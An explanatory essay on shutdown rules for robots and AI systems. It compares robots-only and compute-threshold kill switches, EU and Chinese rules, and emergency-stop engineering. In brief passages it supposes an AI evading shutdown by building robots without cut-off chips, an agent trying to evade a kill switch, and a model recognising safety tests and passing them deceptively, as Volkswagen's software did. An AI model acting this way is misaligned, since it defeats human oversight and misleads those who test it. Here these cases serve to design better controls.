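# Should shutdown rules cover only robots, or all sufficiently powerful computers?

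## What is the choice between a rule for robots and a rule for computers?

A shutdown rule is a legal duty to build in, maintain or obey a means of stopping a machine or an AI system. Lawmakers who want such rules disagree about which machines, systems or firms they should bind. Some focus on machines that move. In August 2026 the Board of Supervisors of San Mateo County, California, unanimously approved a resolution on commercial humanoid robots that provides for permits and emergency kill switches, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026). Others focus on computing, whether or not anything moves. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to keep the means of disabling their own models, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

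Both scopes appear side by side in a short essay that K G Lakmal Deshapriya posted to LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Deshapriya thinks a halt to AI development unrealistic and wants a device that would let development go on under human control. The device is a one-time programmable chip, which a manufacturer sets once and which nobody can rewrite afterwards. The main processor of an AI system would draw its power through this chip. The manufacturer or the owner, and nobody else, could then cut the processor's power at any moment, and no software on the processor could reprogram the chip to prevent it. (How the order would reach the chip, and who might block or forge it, is a difficulty for any remote stop signal.)

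The proposal at first concerns "AI systems", a phrase that covers both a chatbot in a data centre and a walking robot. Deshapriya then recommends a narrower rule that would require the chip in all robots and in robotic military equipment. The essay's ending shifts in the same way, first recommending chips across AI systems and then guidelines for the design of every robot.

Deshapriya narrows the rule from all sufficiently powerful computers to robots because an AI system connected to robots can manipulate the physical world, which Deshapriya thinks is the point at which humans could lose control. If people can stop every robot, the AI can't act physically, whatever happens inside the computer. On this reasoning, robots need the chip but ordinary computers don't.

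Deshapriya admits that an AI could get around the rule by manufacturing robots that lack the chip. The essay treats this as a delay that favours humans, which is plausible because factories take time and people tend to notice them. But to plan and commission the new robots, the AI has to keep running while the chipped ones are shut down. A rule that covers only robots allows this, because the AI's own computer has no cut-off. The wider rule, which puts a chip on the main processor of every AI system, is meant to close that gap, but it would also put a cut-off into a very large number of computers that will never direct a robot.

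### The European Parliament's call of 2017

Legislators have also mixed the two scopes. In January 2017 the European Parliament's legal affairs committee backed a report by Mady Delvaux, a Socialist member from Luxembourg. AFP's *Robots need 'kill switches', warn Euro MPs* (2017) said the report recommended a switch that would let humans shut down a robot at the smallest sign of danger. Delvaux warned in an interview that without such rules robots might turn on their human masters. The full Parliament adopted the resolution that February by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*.

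The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), as adopted, is milder than the headlines. The kill switch appears in one line of an annex, in a model "licence for designers" under which designers "should" integrate obvious opt-out mechanisms so far as reasonable design objectives allow. The engineers' code of conduct in the same annex is expressly voluntary. The resolution called for a shutdown rule but bound no manufacturer, because it only asked the European Commission to propose a law.

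Its scope is less clear. Members wrote of "robots, bots, androids" and of AI that might one day surpass human intellectual capacity, and they wanted humans to keep control over intelligent machines at all times. But they asked the Commission to work from a definition of "smart robot" that includes "at least a minor physical support". Every program runs on a physical computer, so a lawyer could argue that the phrase covers a server. Read alongside the other criteria, which include adapting behaviour and actions to the environment, the phrase more naturally means a body of the robot's own, which excludes a program without one.

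Turner's *Robot Rules* (2018) discusses a kill switch law among several possible "laws for robots", but the law he describes would cover AI systems in general. Each system would need a mechanism for safely interrupting its operations, temporarily or permanently. The word "robot" in a title may therefore mislead readers about what a proposal covers.

### Robots, actuators and compute

From here on, "robot" means a machine that senses its surroundings, computes what to do and acts physically. This includes drones and driverless cars. *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives engineers a similar formal definition: a programmed, actuated mechanism that has a degree of autonomy and moves about, handles things or positions them.

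The ISO definition of a robot includes its control system, meaning the hardware and software that implement its logic and power control and let someone monitor and direct its behaviour. This matters for a shutdown rule because the definition does not require that system to be inside the robot's body. ISO also defines autonomy as performing tasks without human intervention, so it classes an arm that a person operates remotely as a "robotic device", not a robot. A robots-only rule could therefore cover an arm steered by a program but not an identical arm steered by a person.

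An actuator is the part that turns a signal into physical action, such as a motor, a valve or a brake. The signal carries little energy. The force comes from a separate supply of electricity, compressed air or hydraulic fluid, so a person can stop an actuator by cutting off either the signal or the supply. Every robot has actuators, but actuators outside robots also open the valves of pipelines and water works and drive the machinery of power stations.

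Compute means computing hardware and the processing it performs. Engineers measure a whole job, such as training a model, in operations, and a machine's speed in operations per second. A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which a rule applies. A threshold in operations covers models based on the processing used to make them, while one in operations per second covers machines based on how much processing they could do.

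### Where a stop can act

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers want kill switches without making clear what the switches would shut off. Some people use such terms for a policy covering the whole industry rather than a switch on a running system. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that by "off-switch" he means the technical, institutional and legal capability to restrict AI development and deployment if governments decide to (testimony on openparliament.ca). A shutdown rule must specify where in a particular system something stops. Although "kill switch" suggests one button, there are six main candidates.

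#### The actuator

A brake, a lock or a cut in the drive power stops a robot's motion but leaves its computer running, so the robot may still record and send messages. Such a stop can depend very little on software. For example, the Californian company Satyress says that ThreeHalves, a four-legged rescue robot it is developing, has fail-safe brakes and pin locks that immobilise it if a system fails. The company also says that piercing the robot's shared air reservoirs will stop it moving (ChinaTechNews.com, *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To 'Kill It'*, 2026).

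#### The whole machine

Cutting all power stops the motors and the on-board computer together. Deshapriya's chip comes close to this by cutting off the main processor. An emergency stop is a control on or near a machine that overrides its other functions and halts dangerous motion. It may act on the actuators alone or on the whole machine. The difference matters when the machine is holding something up. A robot that loses all power while carrying a patient is not in a safe state, which is a condition in which a stopped system does no further harm.

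Some shutdown rules stop only part of what a machine does. China's industry ministry has drafted a compulsory ethical standard for humanoid robots that would let users switch off the emotional-interaction mode with one touch, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports in *Китай предлага задължителен етичен стандарт за хуманоидните роботи*. The switch would end one kind of conversation, but the robot could still walk.

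#### The AI service

Many AI models run on a company's servers and answer requests over the internet. The company can refuse one request, withdraw the model altogether, or do something in between. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft division that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent (a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by itself) or a customer's entire account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the halt works even if the agent tries to evade it.

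Stopping an AI service can cut off more users than the order covers. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not verify the nationality of its users at that scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, as Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) recounts. Where other systems depend on the service, operators need a safe fallback, a weaker or simpler system that takes over when the main one stops. Stopping the service does not stop copies of a model that run elsewhere.

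#### The chip

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024 that AI chips should work only with valid authorisation, an "operating license" in Axios' account. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes a similar scheme from a group of researchers, in which a co-processor on the chip would hold a cryptographic certificate that a regulator might have to renew periodically. With a renewable permission like this, the machine stops when its signed authorisation expires unless a new one arrives, so nobody has to send a stop order.

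Supporters favor shutdown controls in the chip because it lies beneath the software. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that opposes building highly superhuman AI, argues that if developers build it anyway, software safeguards alone will not keep it under control and people will need to manage it at the hardware level. The drawback is that disabling a chip stops every program running on it, including programs that have nothing to do with AI.

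#### The data centre and the network

Cutting power to a data centre, or to one of its halls, stops every customer's jobs there, but a copy of a model that was running there keeps running if it is in another building.

Cutting the network isolates computers but leaves them running. An agent that needs outside websites can no longer act on them. A robot directed by a distant server stops receiving directions, but its motors still have power, and what it does next depends on how its designers prepared for a lost connection. A robot with its model on board may not be affected at all. Remote shutdown, by contrast, stops a machine with an order sent over the network, so it needs a working connection.

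### Five test cases

Five cases help to compare the scopes.

- A humanoid robot works in a house or factory, with its AI model on a computer in its own body. It needs no connection in order to act. Such machines are no longer rare: 24 Chasa reports that Chinese manufacturers produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026.
- A warehouse fleet consists of some hundreds of wheeled machines. Software in a distant data centre assigns their tasks and routes, and each machine has only a small computer for steering and braking.
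- Grid software controls part of a power grid. It opens and closes circuit breakers and adjusts the output of generators, and it runs on a utility's servers.
- A software agent has no body. It runs on a commercial AI service, where it writes and executes code, sends messages and makes payments.
- A home computer runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and use on their own hardware. No company stands between the user and the model.

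The table uses the plain meaning of each scope, without the improvements a drafter might make. "Powerful computers" means computers able to run a dangerous AI system, identified by a compute threshold.

| Test case | Rule for robots only | Rule for powerful computers | Where a stop could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot | Covered | Covered only if its on-board computer passes the threshold | Actuator, whole machine, chip |
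| Warehouse fleet | Machines covered; data centre doubtful | Data centre covered if it passes the threshold; machines not | All six points |
| Grid software | Not covered | Covered only if its servers pass the threshold | Actuators of the grid, servers, network |
| Software agent | Not covered | Covered if the service's computers pass the threshold | AI service, chip, data centre, network |
| Home computer | Not covered | Covered only if the threshold is low | Whole machine, chip, network |

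Whether a rule for robots covers the warehouse's planning software depends on the definition of a robot. ISO counts the control system as part of the robot. Under that definition, the planning software is arguably part of several hundred robots, and the rule would extend to the data centre where it runs. If "robot" means only the body, the rule covers just the machines in the warehouse. The people who drafted the rule may not have considered which definition they meant.

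Grid software is a difficult case for Deshapriya's reasoning. It acts on the physical world through actuators, which is the power meant to justify the cut-off chip, but no part of a grid is a robot in the ordinary sense. It also needs little compute, since a single command can open a breaker at the wrong moment. A robots-only rule leaves it out, and a rule with a high compute threshold may too. The home computer can also fall outside both rules, unless the threshold is so low that it covers many machines used for games and film editing.

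The rule for robots and the rule for computers overlap, but each covers some cases that the other can miss. A humanoid with a modest on-board computer falls under the robots rule and can fall outside the computers rule, while the reverse is true of the software agent. Only the warehouse fleet clearly falls under both, and there the robots rule would stop the wheels while the computers rule would stop the software that directs them.

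## Is a robot different enough from a computer to need its own law?

A legislature could put humanoids and data centres under one rule, or decide that robots raise problems that computer law does not handle. Two writers argued over this in 2014. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks robots raise distinct problems, while Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner, thinks they raise the same problems as computers. Doctorow was answering a draft of Calo's article, which was already online when Boing Boing's *Robots and the law* (2014) carried its abstract that March. Neither was writing about kill switches, but Calo's case for a separate robot law could support a robots-only shutdown rule, and Doctorow's objection would rule out some shutdown rules altogether.

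### Calo's three features

In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, Calo (2015) defines a robot by the familiar test of sensing, processing and acting, and treats each as a matter of degree. Acting means changing the surroundings directly, so a machine that only supplies information is not a robot. A laptop with a camera senses and processes but does not act. A remote-controlled toy car with a camera senses and acts but leaves the processing to the person holding the controls. Calo also identifies three features of robots that he expects to unsettle the law as the internet did.

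The first difference is embodiment. American law has long given software makers some protection from liability. If a word processor freezes and destroys a manuscript, hardly anyone thinks of suing, and in 1994 a federal appeals court barred an IBM customer from recovering damages for lost data. The doctrine behind that decision covers only economic loss, and courts have let claims go ahead where faulty software injured someone. A programming error that destroys an afternoon's work on a laptop can break a bystander's arm when it occurs in a robot, and Calo expects the existing arrangement to break down as more software controls moving machines.

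Calo calls the second feature emergence, meaning useful behaviour that nobody predicted. He avoids the word "autonomy" because it suggests that the machine forms intentions. Suppose an owner sends a robot to deliver a package, and the robot does so in an unexpected way that badly injures somebody. A criminal court asks what the owner intended or knew, and a civil court asks what the owner should have foreseen. If the manufacturer built the robot to find its own solutions, both courts may answer "nothing", and the victim would then have nobody to hold responsible.

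The third, social valence, is people's tendency to respond to robots as if they were living agents. Soldiers have put themselves in danger to save military robots. In experiments by the psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues, people attributed mental states to robots and found it hard to cause the robots discomfort, although they did not think of them as alive. People who feel this way may also hesitate to press a stop button, though Calo does not draw that conclusion.

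Of Calo's three features (embodiment, emergence and social valence), only embodiment still sets robots apart. Several of Calo's own examples of emergence have no body, including a program that buys random items on Amazon and algorithms that trade shares. Cofone (2018) later used the same three features to classify AI agents in general. Calo wrote in 2015 that robots feel more like social actors than any earlier technology does, but so many people have since formed attachments to chatbots that China has regulated them. *The Path of Robotics Law* (Balkin, 2015) objected that a technology has no essential features apart from how people use it. People may treat the same robot as a person for some purposes and as an object for others, and Balkin draws no sharp line between robots and AI agents.

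Even embodiment has borderline cases. Calo imagines a room in which a program projects the figure of a person, talks with visitors and orders takeaway food on a line of credit. He thinks it would take "a somewhat arbitrary purism" to deny that this system acts upon the world. Without the projector, the system would be close to the software agent among the five test cases.

### Doctorow's reply

Doctorow answered in a 2014 Guardian column, *Why it is not possible to regulate robots*. He prefers the picture in Robert Heinlein's science fiction, where a large computer in a bunker directs mobile machines much as a desktop computer directs a printer. The warehouse fleet among the test cases works like this. In such a system, the software matters most and the moving machines are peripherals.

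1. A robot is a machine, no different in principle from a car or a sewing machine, with a general-purpose computer in control. The software on that computer is what makes it a robot.
2. A rule about what a robot's code may do is therefore a rule about which instructions a computer may execute.
3. Engineers know how to build only one kind of computer, the kind that can run every program. They do not know how to build one that runs every program except those that a legislature dislikes.
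4. A manufacturer can add a lock that makes a forbidden program harder to run, but an owner who wants to run it can get round the lock.
5. Legislators then have to protect the lock with more law, including bans on telling people about flaws in their own devices. People who rely on those devices are left ignorant of defects that criminals and spies can exploit.
6. A rule that restricts robots' code will therefore fail, as copyright locks have failed, and will make computers less safe for their users.

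The claim about general-purpose computers comes from a lecture Doctorow gave in December 2011 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Berlin. He presented the fight over copied films and music as the first of many, because every industry that computers enter will eventually want a computer that cannot run certain programs. He argued that a legislature can ban hands-free phones from cars by having a feature removed, whereas a computer that refuses certain programs is a complete computer with added software that works against its owner. The 2014 column extends the argument from copyright to robots.

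A general-purpose processor can run any program that fits in its memory, and no method can examine every possible program and determine what it will do. These limits don't make locks useless. Phones and games consoles check a cryptographic signature before they run a program, and most owners never get past the check. Doctorow admits that iPhones refuse software Apple has not approved, but attributes this more to laws against tampering than to the engineering.

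He also gives the best example against his own argument, which is his blender. It has an interlock that stops it running with the lid off. He reckons he could defeat the interlock in about ten minutes with tools from a kitchen drawer, yet it has so far kept him from slicing off his fingers. An interlock can prevent most accidents even if a determined owner can defeat it.

Much therefore depends on whom a shutdown rule is meant to stop. Doctorow distinguishes a robot that does what its owner wants, which he thinks is hard and important to build, from one designed to thwart its owner, which he calls a fool's errand and dangerous. An emergency stop within the owner's reach fits the first kind, while a switch that lets the authorities halt a machine against its owner's will fits the second. In *How Laws Restricting Tech Actually Expose Us to Greater Harm*, Doctorow (2014) recalls a traveller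 at an airport who needed the only socket to charge his robotic leg. A broad robot rule could cover that leg, and it would matter to the wearer who else could switch it off.

Deshapriya's cut-off chip is meant to work against the AI, not the owner. An AI confined to a processor cannot unscrew the casing and bridge a wire unless it directs a robot or persuades a person to do it. Doctorow's point about owners with tools therefore applies much less here.

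### Restricting programs and requiring an external stop

Suppose a law requires every robot to have a relay, an electrically operated switch, that cuts the current to the motors when someone presses a button. The motors stop whatever program the robot's computer is running, even one its manufacturer never approved, because the relay works without inspecting the program. Doctorow may be right that nobody can build a computer that refuses selected programs, but the relay would still work.

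The owner can still tamper with the relay, but someone has to open up each robot by hand to do it, and an inspector can see the result. By contrast, once somebody has written a program that defeats a software lock, anyone can copy it to every machine of the same model. The law already uses inspections and penalties to deal with similar physical tampering, such as disabling the safety guards on factory machines.

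The relay has this advantage only if it is truly separate from the computer. If the button merely sends a request to the robot's main processor, the stop depends on the program's response, and the law has ended up regulating code after all. (How engineers keep the two apart is part of emergency-stop design.)

A remote shutdown rule is harder to confine to robots. In a forum thread on the podcast of *Why it is not possible to regulate robots*, a reader objected that a government could require robots above a certain capability to have special hardware, including a back door for remote deactivation. The reader didn't recommend this, and it is possible, but a back door that receives orders over a network needs software to tell genuine orders from forged ones, and somebody can attack that software. Doctorow's column describes a precedent, a surveillance tool on sale to police forces around the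 world that got into its targets' computers by posing as an iTunes update.

A switch that cuts the power to a server halts every program on it, just as the relay halts every motion of the robot, so the possibility of an external stop does not by itself justify a separate law for robots. With a robot, however, the aim is usually to end dangerous motion, and cutting the motor current does that and little else. With a server, the aim may be to stop one dangerous AI model while payroll and hospital records on the same machine stay available, which a plain power switch cannot do. A more selective device has to tell one program from another, so Doctorow's objection applies again, as it does to any control built into a chip to block AI work and let other work through.

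This makes embodiment matter in a practical way that Calo did not discuss. Cutting power to a robot's actuators, which lie between its computer and the people it might hurt, can be both a crude and a precise way to stop it. General computing often has no equivalent point where a stop can be applied.

### Cars and aircraft

Doctorow accepts that governments regulate cars, drills and implanted defibrillators, but he doubts that they can regulate the computer inside by telling manufacturers how to build it. This seems too pessimistic, given how cars are regulated. American safety standards require electronic stability control in new passenger cars. A computer compares where the driver is steering with how the car is turning, and brakes individual wheels to correct a skid. The standard describes this function and tests it by putting the car through a set steering manoeuvre on a track. It works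 without forbidding the computer to do anything else.

Aviation authorities approve a type of aircraft together with its flight-control software, and they demand more evidence that the software is correct where a failure would be more dangerous. The processor doesn't prevent an airline from loading a different program, but the airline would lose its legal permission to fly the aircraft, which is enough to deter it.

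Doctorow's column proposes similar measures: public reviews of code, the equivalent of a driving test for self-driving cars, conditions set by insurers, liability for bad programming, and professional bodies that can strike off unethical engineers. Its title overstates his argument, since he rejects one method of regulating robots but recommends several others.

Software can behave differently when it is being tested, which supports his suspicion of code. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced the exhaust fumes during them. An AI model that can recognise a safety test could pass it in the same way. A relay in the motor circuit has no software to detect a test, which is another reason to put the stop outside the computer.

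Regulators of cars and aircraft also rely on these machines being large, registered and easy to inspect. Robots share some of these advantages, but software has hardly any of them, because a user can quickly copy a program to a computer that inspectors don't know about. This is a reason to treat robots as machines, whatever software they run.

Doctorow's strongest challenge is that bad code can kill whether it runs a self-driving car or a set of traffic signals. He cannot think of a legal principle that would apply to the robot and not be useful for the computer. In the United States, the cabinet at a junction usually contains a separate monitor that watches the circuits to the lamps. If two conflicting green lights come on together, the monitor overrides the computer and sets the whole junction flashing. Nobody calls this system a robot, yet it has an external stop. The principle of putting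 an independent stop between a computer and whatever it can use to hurt people fits both cars and traffic signals, as Doctorow predicted. But it does not extend to all computers, because a software agent that moves money has no lamps or motors for such a stop to act on.

### One harm, two Chinese rulebooks

China has already tried separate rules for robots and software, and both sets address the same harm, emotional dependence on a machine. China regulated software first, in July 2026, by restricting apps on which people can simulate a relationship with an AI and requiring providers to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, according to a dpa report, Rhein-Zeitung's *Taste zum Ausschalten*. The same rules prohibit companies from offering AI companions to minors and require platforms to act when users become infatuated with artificial partners, according to Hindustan Times' *China proposes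 rules to prevent people from getting emotionally attached*.

A proposal for robots followed on 2 December, when the industry ministry announced its plan for the compulsory humanoid standard with the one-touch control for the emotional mode. According to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026), a robot would have to identify itself as a robot the whole time it is on and could not encourage users to depend on it emotionally. Users would have to confirm any intimate physical contact in advance. Each robot would also carry a unique, tamper-proof identifier to make it easier to trace.

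The plan is at an early stage. According to ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026), the ministry took comments until 9 December on a project to write the standard and allows 18 months for the writing, in which the manufacturers UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot are taking part. Other standards in the same package of nine cover electrical and mechanical safety, so the one-touch control is separate from any emergency stop they may require.

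The two sets of rules overlap heavily. Both are meant to make clear to users that the machine is artificial and to prevent dependence. Only the duty to confirm intimate contact depends on the machine having a body. Reports of the humanoid proposal mention no ban on companions for minors, so a company barred from offering a child an AI companion on a phone might be able to sell the same companion inside a humanoid, unless the July rules also cover the online service behind the robot.

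The one-touch control also shows the limits of an external stop. An emotional mode has no power supply of its own, and the same language model may both console a lonely user and answer a question about the weather, so a relay cannot cut off only the consolation. The manufacturer has to provide the control in software, which makes the requirement a rule about programs even though it applies to a type of machine. Doctorow would probably not mind the button, since it makes the robot obey its user. He might object to the limit on "excessive emotional companionship", because some users will want that companionship. Users who can install other software on the robot can also get around the limit.

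A second ministry also limits its rules to machines with bodies. The science ministry's ethical guidelines of 30 November apply to research and development on "intelligent robots" and are based on embodied intelligence, meaning AI combined with a physical body, as ITHome's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则* explains. Developers must ensure that people can pause, adjust or terminate a robot. They must also not optimise for stronger emotional attachment, according to Global Times' *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation*. Requiring a way to halt a moving machine makes sense for robots in particular, but the ban on optimising for attachment would make just as much sense for chatbots, which these guidelines do not cover.

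Separate rulebooks do have a practical advantage, because a product standard binds the manufacturer before a robot leaves the factory, whereas rules for an online service bind the provider for as long as the service runs. China is putting a lot of effort into product standards. In August it proposed at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, according to RTHK's *China moots at least 100 standards for humanoid robots* (2026). On this evidence, a robot's body justifies separate rules about motion and contact, but not about harms from conversation.

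The difficulty grows when a robot needs a distant computer to hold a conversation. Moxie, a companion robot for children made by the American company Embodied, could not work without the company's servers. Dagens PS's *Kina vill stoppa robotar från att spela på våra känslor* recounts that when Embodied announced in December 2024 that it was closing down, videos spread of children crying at the news that their robot friend would disappear. Nothing had gone wrong with the robots' bodies. A shutdown rule for robots would have covered the toy, but perhaps not the servers it needed to speak.

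## How is a single robot stopped safely?

The main part of an emergency stop is a relay that cuts power to the motors. Factories had emergency stops long before their machines ran AI models. The harder problem is what the machine will do after it loses power.

### What happens after someone presses the button

Suppose a worker sees an industrial robot arm swing towards a colleague and presses the red button on the control panel. In a typical design, this happens:

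1. The button opens an electrical contact and locks in the pressed position. Current flows through that contact whenever the arm is free to move, so pressing the button interrupts a current instead of sending a message. A severed cable has the same effect, which means that damage to the wiring also stops the arm.
2. A safety relay detects the loss of current. It usually watches two parallel circuits from the same button, so one stuck contact cannot disable the stop. If the circuits disagree, the relay stops the arm and blocks a restart until someone repairs the fault.
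3. The safety relay removes the drive power. It either opens the heavy switches that feed the motors or blocks the electronics that shape the motors' current. The main computer, which plans the arm's movements, has no part in this and no means of preventing it.
4. Brakes clamp the joints. Springs push the brakes closed, and during normal work electricity holds them open against the springs. When the power goes, the brakes therefore close by themselves and the arm does not sag.
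5. Once the danger is over, the worker twists the button to release it. Nothing moves yet, because the arm needs a separate command to start.

The separate start command protects anyone still within reach of the arm. Without it, a colleague who released the pressed button could start the arm while someone was leaning past it. The main computer usually keeps its own power, so engineers can read its logs afterwards.

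Many factories now use a small safety controller instead of a relay. The controller runs software, but its program is short and fixed, so an assessor can check it more thoroughly than anyone can check a large AI model.

### The three stop categories

Cutting power immediately is not always the quickest or safest way to stop a motor. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, therefore defines three stop categories, numbered 0 to 2. A manual from the Danish motor maker JVL quotes the definitions.

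In a category 0 stop, the machine's actuators lose power at once. The standard calls this an uncontrolled stop because nothing controls the motion after that. The motor coasts down or a mechanical brake stops it, as Lenze's *Stop-categories (EN 60204)* explains. A small drill stops almost immediately, but a heavy drum can keep turning for a long time, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the machine's zone of operation until it stops. The American standard for industrial machinery, NFPA 79, has the same categories. For category 0, it requires relays that do not hold their position without current, and a reset before the machine runs again, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*.

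In a category 1 stop, the motors bring the machine to rest before their power is cut. The *Product manual* for the IRC5, an industrial robot controller made by ABB, gives a typical figure of about one second before the controller cuts the drive power. If the tip of the arm is moving at two metres per second and slows evenly over that second, it travels another metre before it stops. Whoever installs the arm has to allow for that metre when placing fences and sensors.

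In a category 2 stop, the motors brake the machine and then stay powered to hold it in position. This suits an arm that must stay still while a worker loads a part. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, a category 2 stop is not for emergencies.

| Category | Power to the motors | Suits | Does not suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut at once | Light machines that friction or brakes halt quickly; faults in the motor control itself | Heavy spinning parts; anything that only the motors hold up |
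| 1 | Kept until the machine is at rest, then cut | Large robot arms, fast spindles, loaded conveyors | Machines whose motor control has failed |
| 2 | Kept throughout | Pauses in normal work | Emergencies |

According to the standard quoted by JVL, an emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, and it must override every other function in every operating mode. The designer chooses between the two categories after a risk assessment.

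Braking in a category 1 stop relies on motor control that may itself be at fault, so the safety circuit usually contains a timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the machine has slowed down. The designer can guarantee the power cut but not the braking. Schneider Electric states that the controlled braking in its own category 1 stop is not safety-relevant.

### What current rules require

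The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027, and a 2006 directive remains in force until then. The regulation covers more than robots because its main definition of machinery is an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system. The definition does not require sensing or intelligence. The regulation therefore covers a mechanical arm whether a program or a person steers it, unlike a rule based on ISO's definition of a robot.

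The regulation has large exceptions. It leaves out road vehicles and aircraft that other EU laws cover, as well as machines specially designed for the military or the police. It also leaves out information technology equipment and household appliances that EU laws on electrical or radio equipment cover. A manufacturer might argue that a humanoid sold for housework is a household appliance, which would matter a lot if people start to buy such robots.

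Machinery covered by the regulation must have at least one emergency stop device that is easy to see and quick to reach. The device must work at all times and stop the dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". Releasing it must not restart the machine, only allow it to be restarted. Manufacturers may omit the device from hand-held machines and from machines where it would not reduce the risk. The regulation treats emergency stops as a backup to guards and other protection, so manufacturers can't use them as a substitute.

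These stopping rules do not apply to a mobile machine's travel. Instead, the regulation requires that the machine can slow down, stop and stay put safely on any ground and slope it is meant for. Where necessary for safety, the machine must also have an emergency device with fully independent controls, in case the main brake fails or loses its energy supply. A walking robot's arms and legs may therefore come under different requirements.

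Autonomous mobile machinery, such as the wheeled machines in the warehouse fleet, has further duties. It must work inside a protected enclosure, or detect people and obstacles nearby, or both. Where relevant, it must also let a remote supervisor follow what it is doing. The supervisor may only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position, and may do so only while able to see the working area, directly or through a camera. If the supervisory function is switched off, the machine must not be able to operate. But it has to perform its safety functions by itself even when a supervisor is giving orders, so a slow or distracted supervisor should not be the only protection. (Remote orders to many machines at once raise further problems.)

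The regulation also covers unplanned loss of power or of a network connection. Neither may lead to a hazardous situation or cause any part of the machine, or anything it is holding, to fall. The arms of a robot carrying a patient, for example, must not go limp.

The regulation mostly states aims. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, notes that technical detail comes mainly from European standards. The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot as its manufacturer supplies it, and part 2 covers the complete installation, including tools, fences and sensors. The standard distinguishes an emergency stop, which a person triggers, from a protective stop, which a device such as a light curtain triggers when somebody comes too close. The 2025 edition gives more detail on which safety functions a robot needs and how reliable they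 have to be. It also incorporates an earlier specification for robots that share a workspace with people and adds cybersecurity requirements.

ISO 10218 covers robots in industrial settings, but not consumer, medical or military robots. It also does not solve the problem of a robot that has to balance. ISO began a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay stable, whether they have legs or wheels. It was still a working draft in 2025. ISO standards often take about three years to write, so publication could easily come after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply. The Information reports that work on standards for humanoids has exposed a rift among roboticists over how strict the standards should be.

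The regulation's stability clause also applies to humanoids. Machinery must be stable enough not to overturn or fall during any action, and if its shape doesn't make it stable enough, the manufacturer must provide a way to anchor it. Few walking robots could meet this requirement literally. Where current technology can't achieve one of the regulation's aims, the manufacturer must come as close as possible, which leaves a lot to each manufacturer's own risk assessment.

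### Why cutting the power can injure someone

A robot arm bolted to the floor stays in place when it loses power, but a humanoid falls over because its motors must constantly adjust to keep it upright.

Brakes that lock a humanoid robot's joints do not always keep it from falling. The locked robot stays upright only while its weight is over its feet and nobody pushes it. In the middle of a step, its weight is often not over its feet, so it topples stiffly.

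None of the three stop categories fits this machine well. Category 0 makes it collapse immediately. Category 1 makes it collapse slightly later, unless it first gets into a position it can hold without power. Category 2 keeps the robot upright, but the standard does not accept category 2 as an emergency stop, because powered motors can still move.

In the essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the Roomba maker iRobot, argues that a full-size humanoid robot could cause a different class of injuries from a half-size one. Many people have stood close to a half-size humanoid and felt safe, and they assume that a full-size one will be much the same. But doubling every length of a robot multiplies its volume, and therefore its mass, by eight, so Brooks concludes that the full-size robot needs eight times as much energy.

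A rough calculation shows how this works out in a fall. Take a robot 0.9 metres tall with a mass of 10 kg, and an exact copy at twice the height. The copy is 1.8 metres tall and has a mass of 80 kg. Suppose that each topples from standing to lying, and that its centre of mass drops by half its height. The energy of the fall is the mass times the acceleration due to gravity times the drop:

- Small robot: 10 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.45 m = about 44 joules
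- Large robot: 80 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.9 m = about 706 joules

A robot scaled up to twice the height falls with 16 times the energy. Brooks's figure of eight is right for the mass, and for the force needed to give the robot the same acceleration, but it doesn't account for the robot falling twice as far. The energy of a fall therefore grows with the fourth power of height. For a robot 50 per cent taller, Brooks gives a factor of about 3.4, but the energy increases about fivefold.

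The small robot has as much energy as a 20 kg sack of cement dropped from about 22 centimetres, and the large one as much as the same sack dropped from 3.6 metres. How badly a robot hurts someone also depends on which part of it hits them and where on the body.

Real robots are not exact scaled copies of one another. Unitree, the Chinese manufacturer, lists its G1 at about 1.3 metres and 35 kg and its H1 at about 1.8 metres and 47 kg. The same calculation gives about 220 joules for a falling G1 and about 410 for a falling H1, which is less than double. An exact enlargement of the G1 to the H1's height would weigh more than 90 kg, so designers can evidently save a lot of weight. But Brooks warns that a larger robot may need proportionally thicker legs, because a leg's strength depends on its cross-section, which grows more slowly than the mass it has to carry. His conclusion that a small humanoid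 is a poor guide to a large one still holds, but the factor for any particular pair of robots could be well below eight or above 16.

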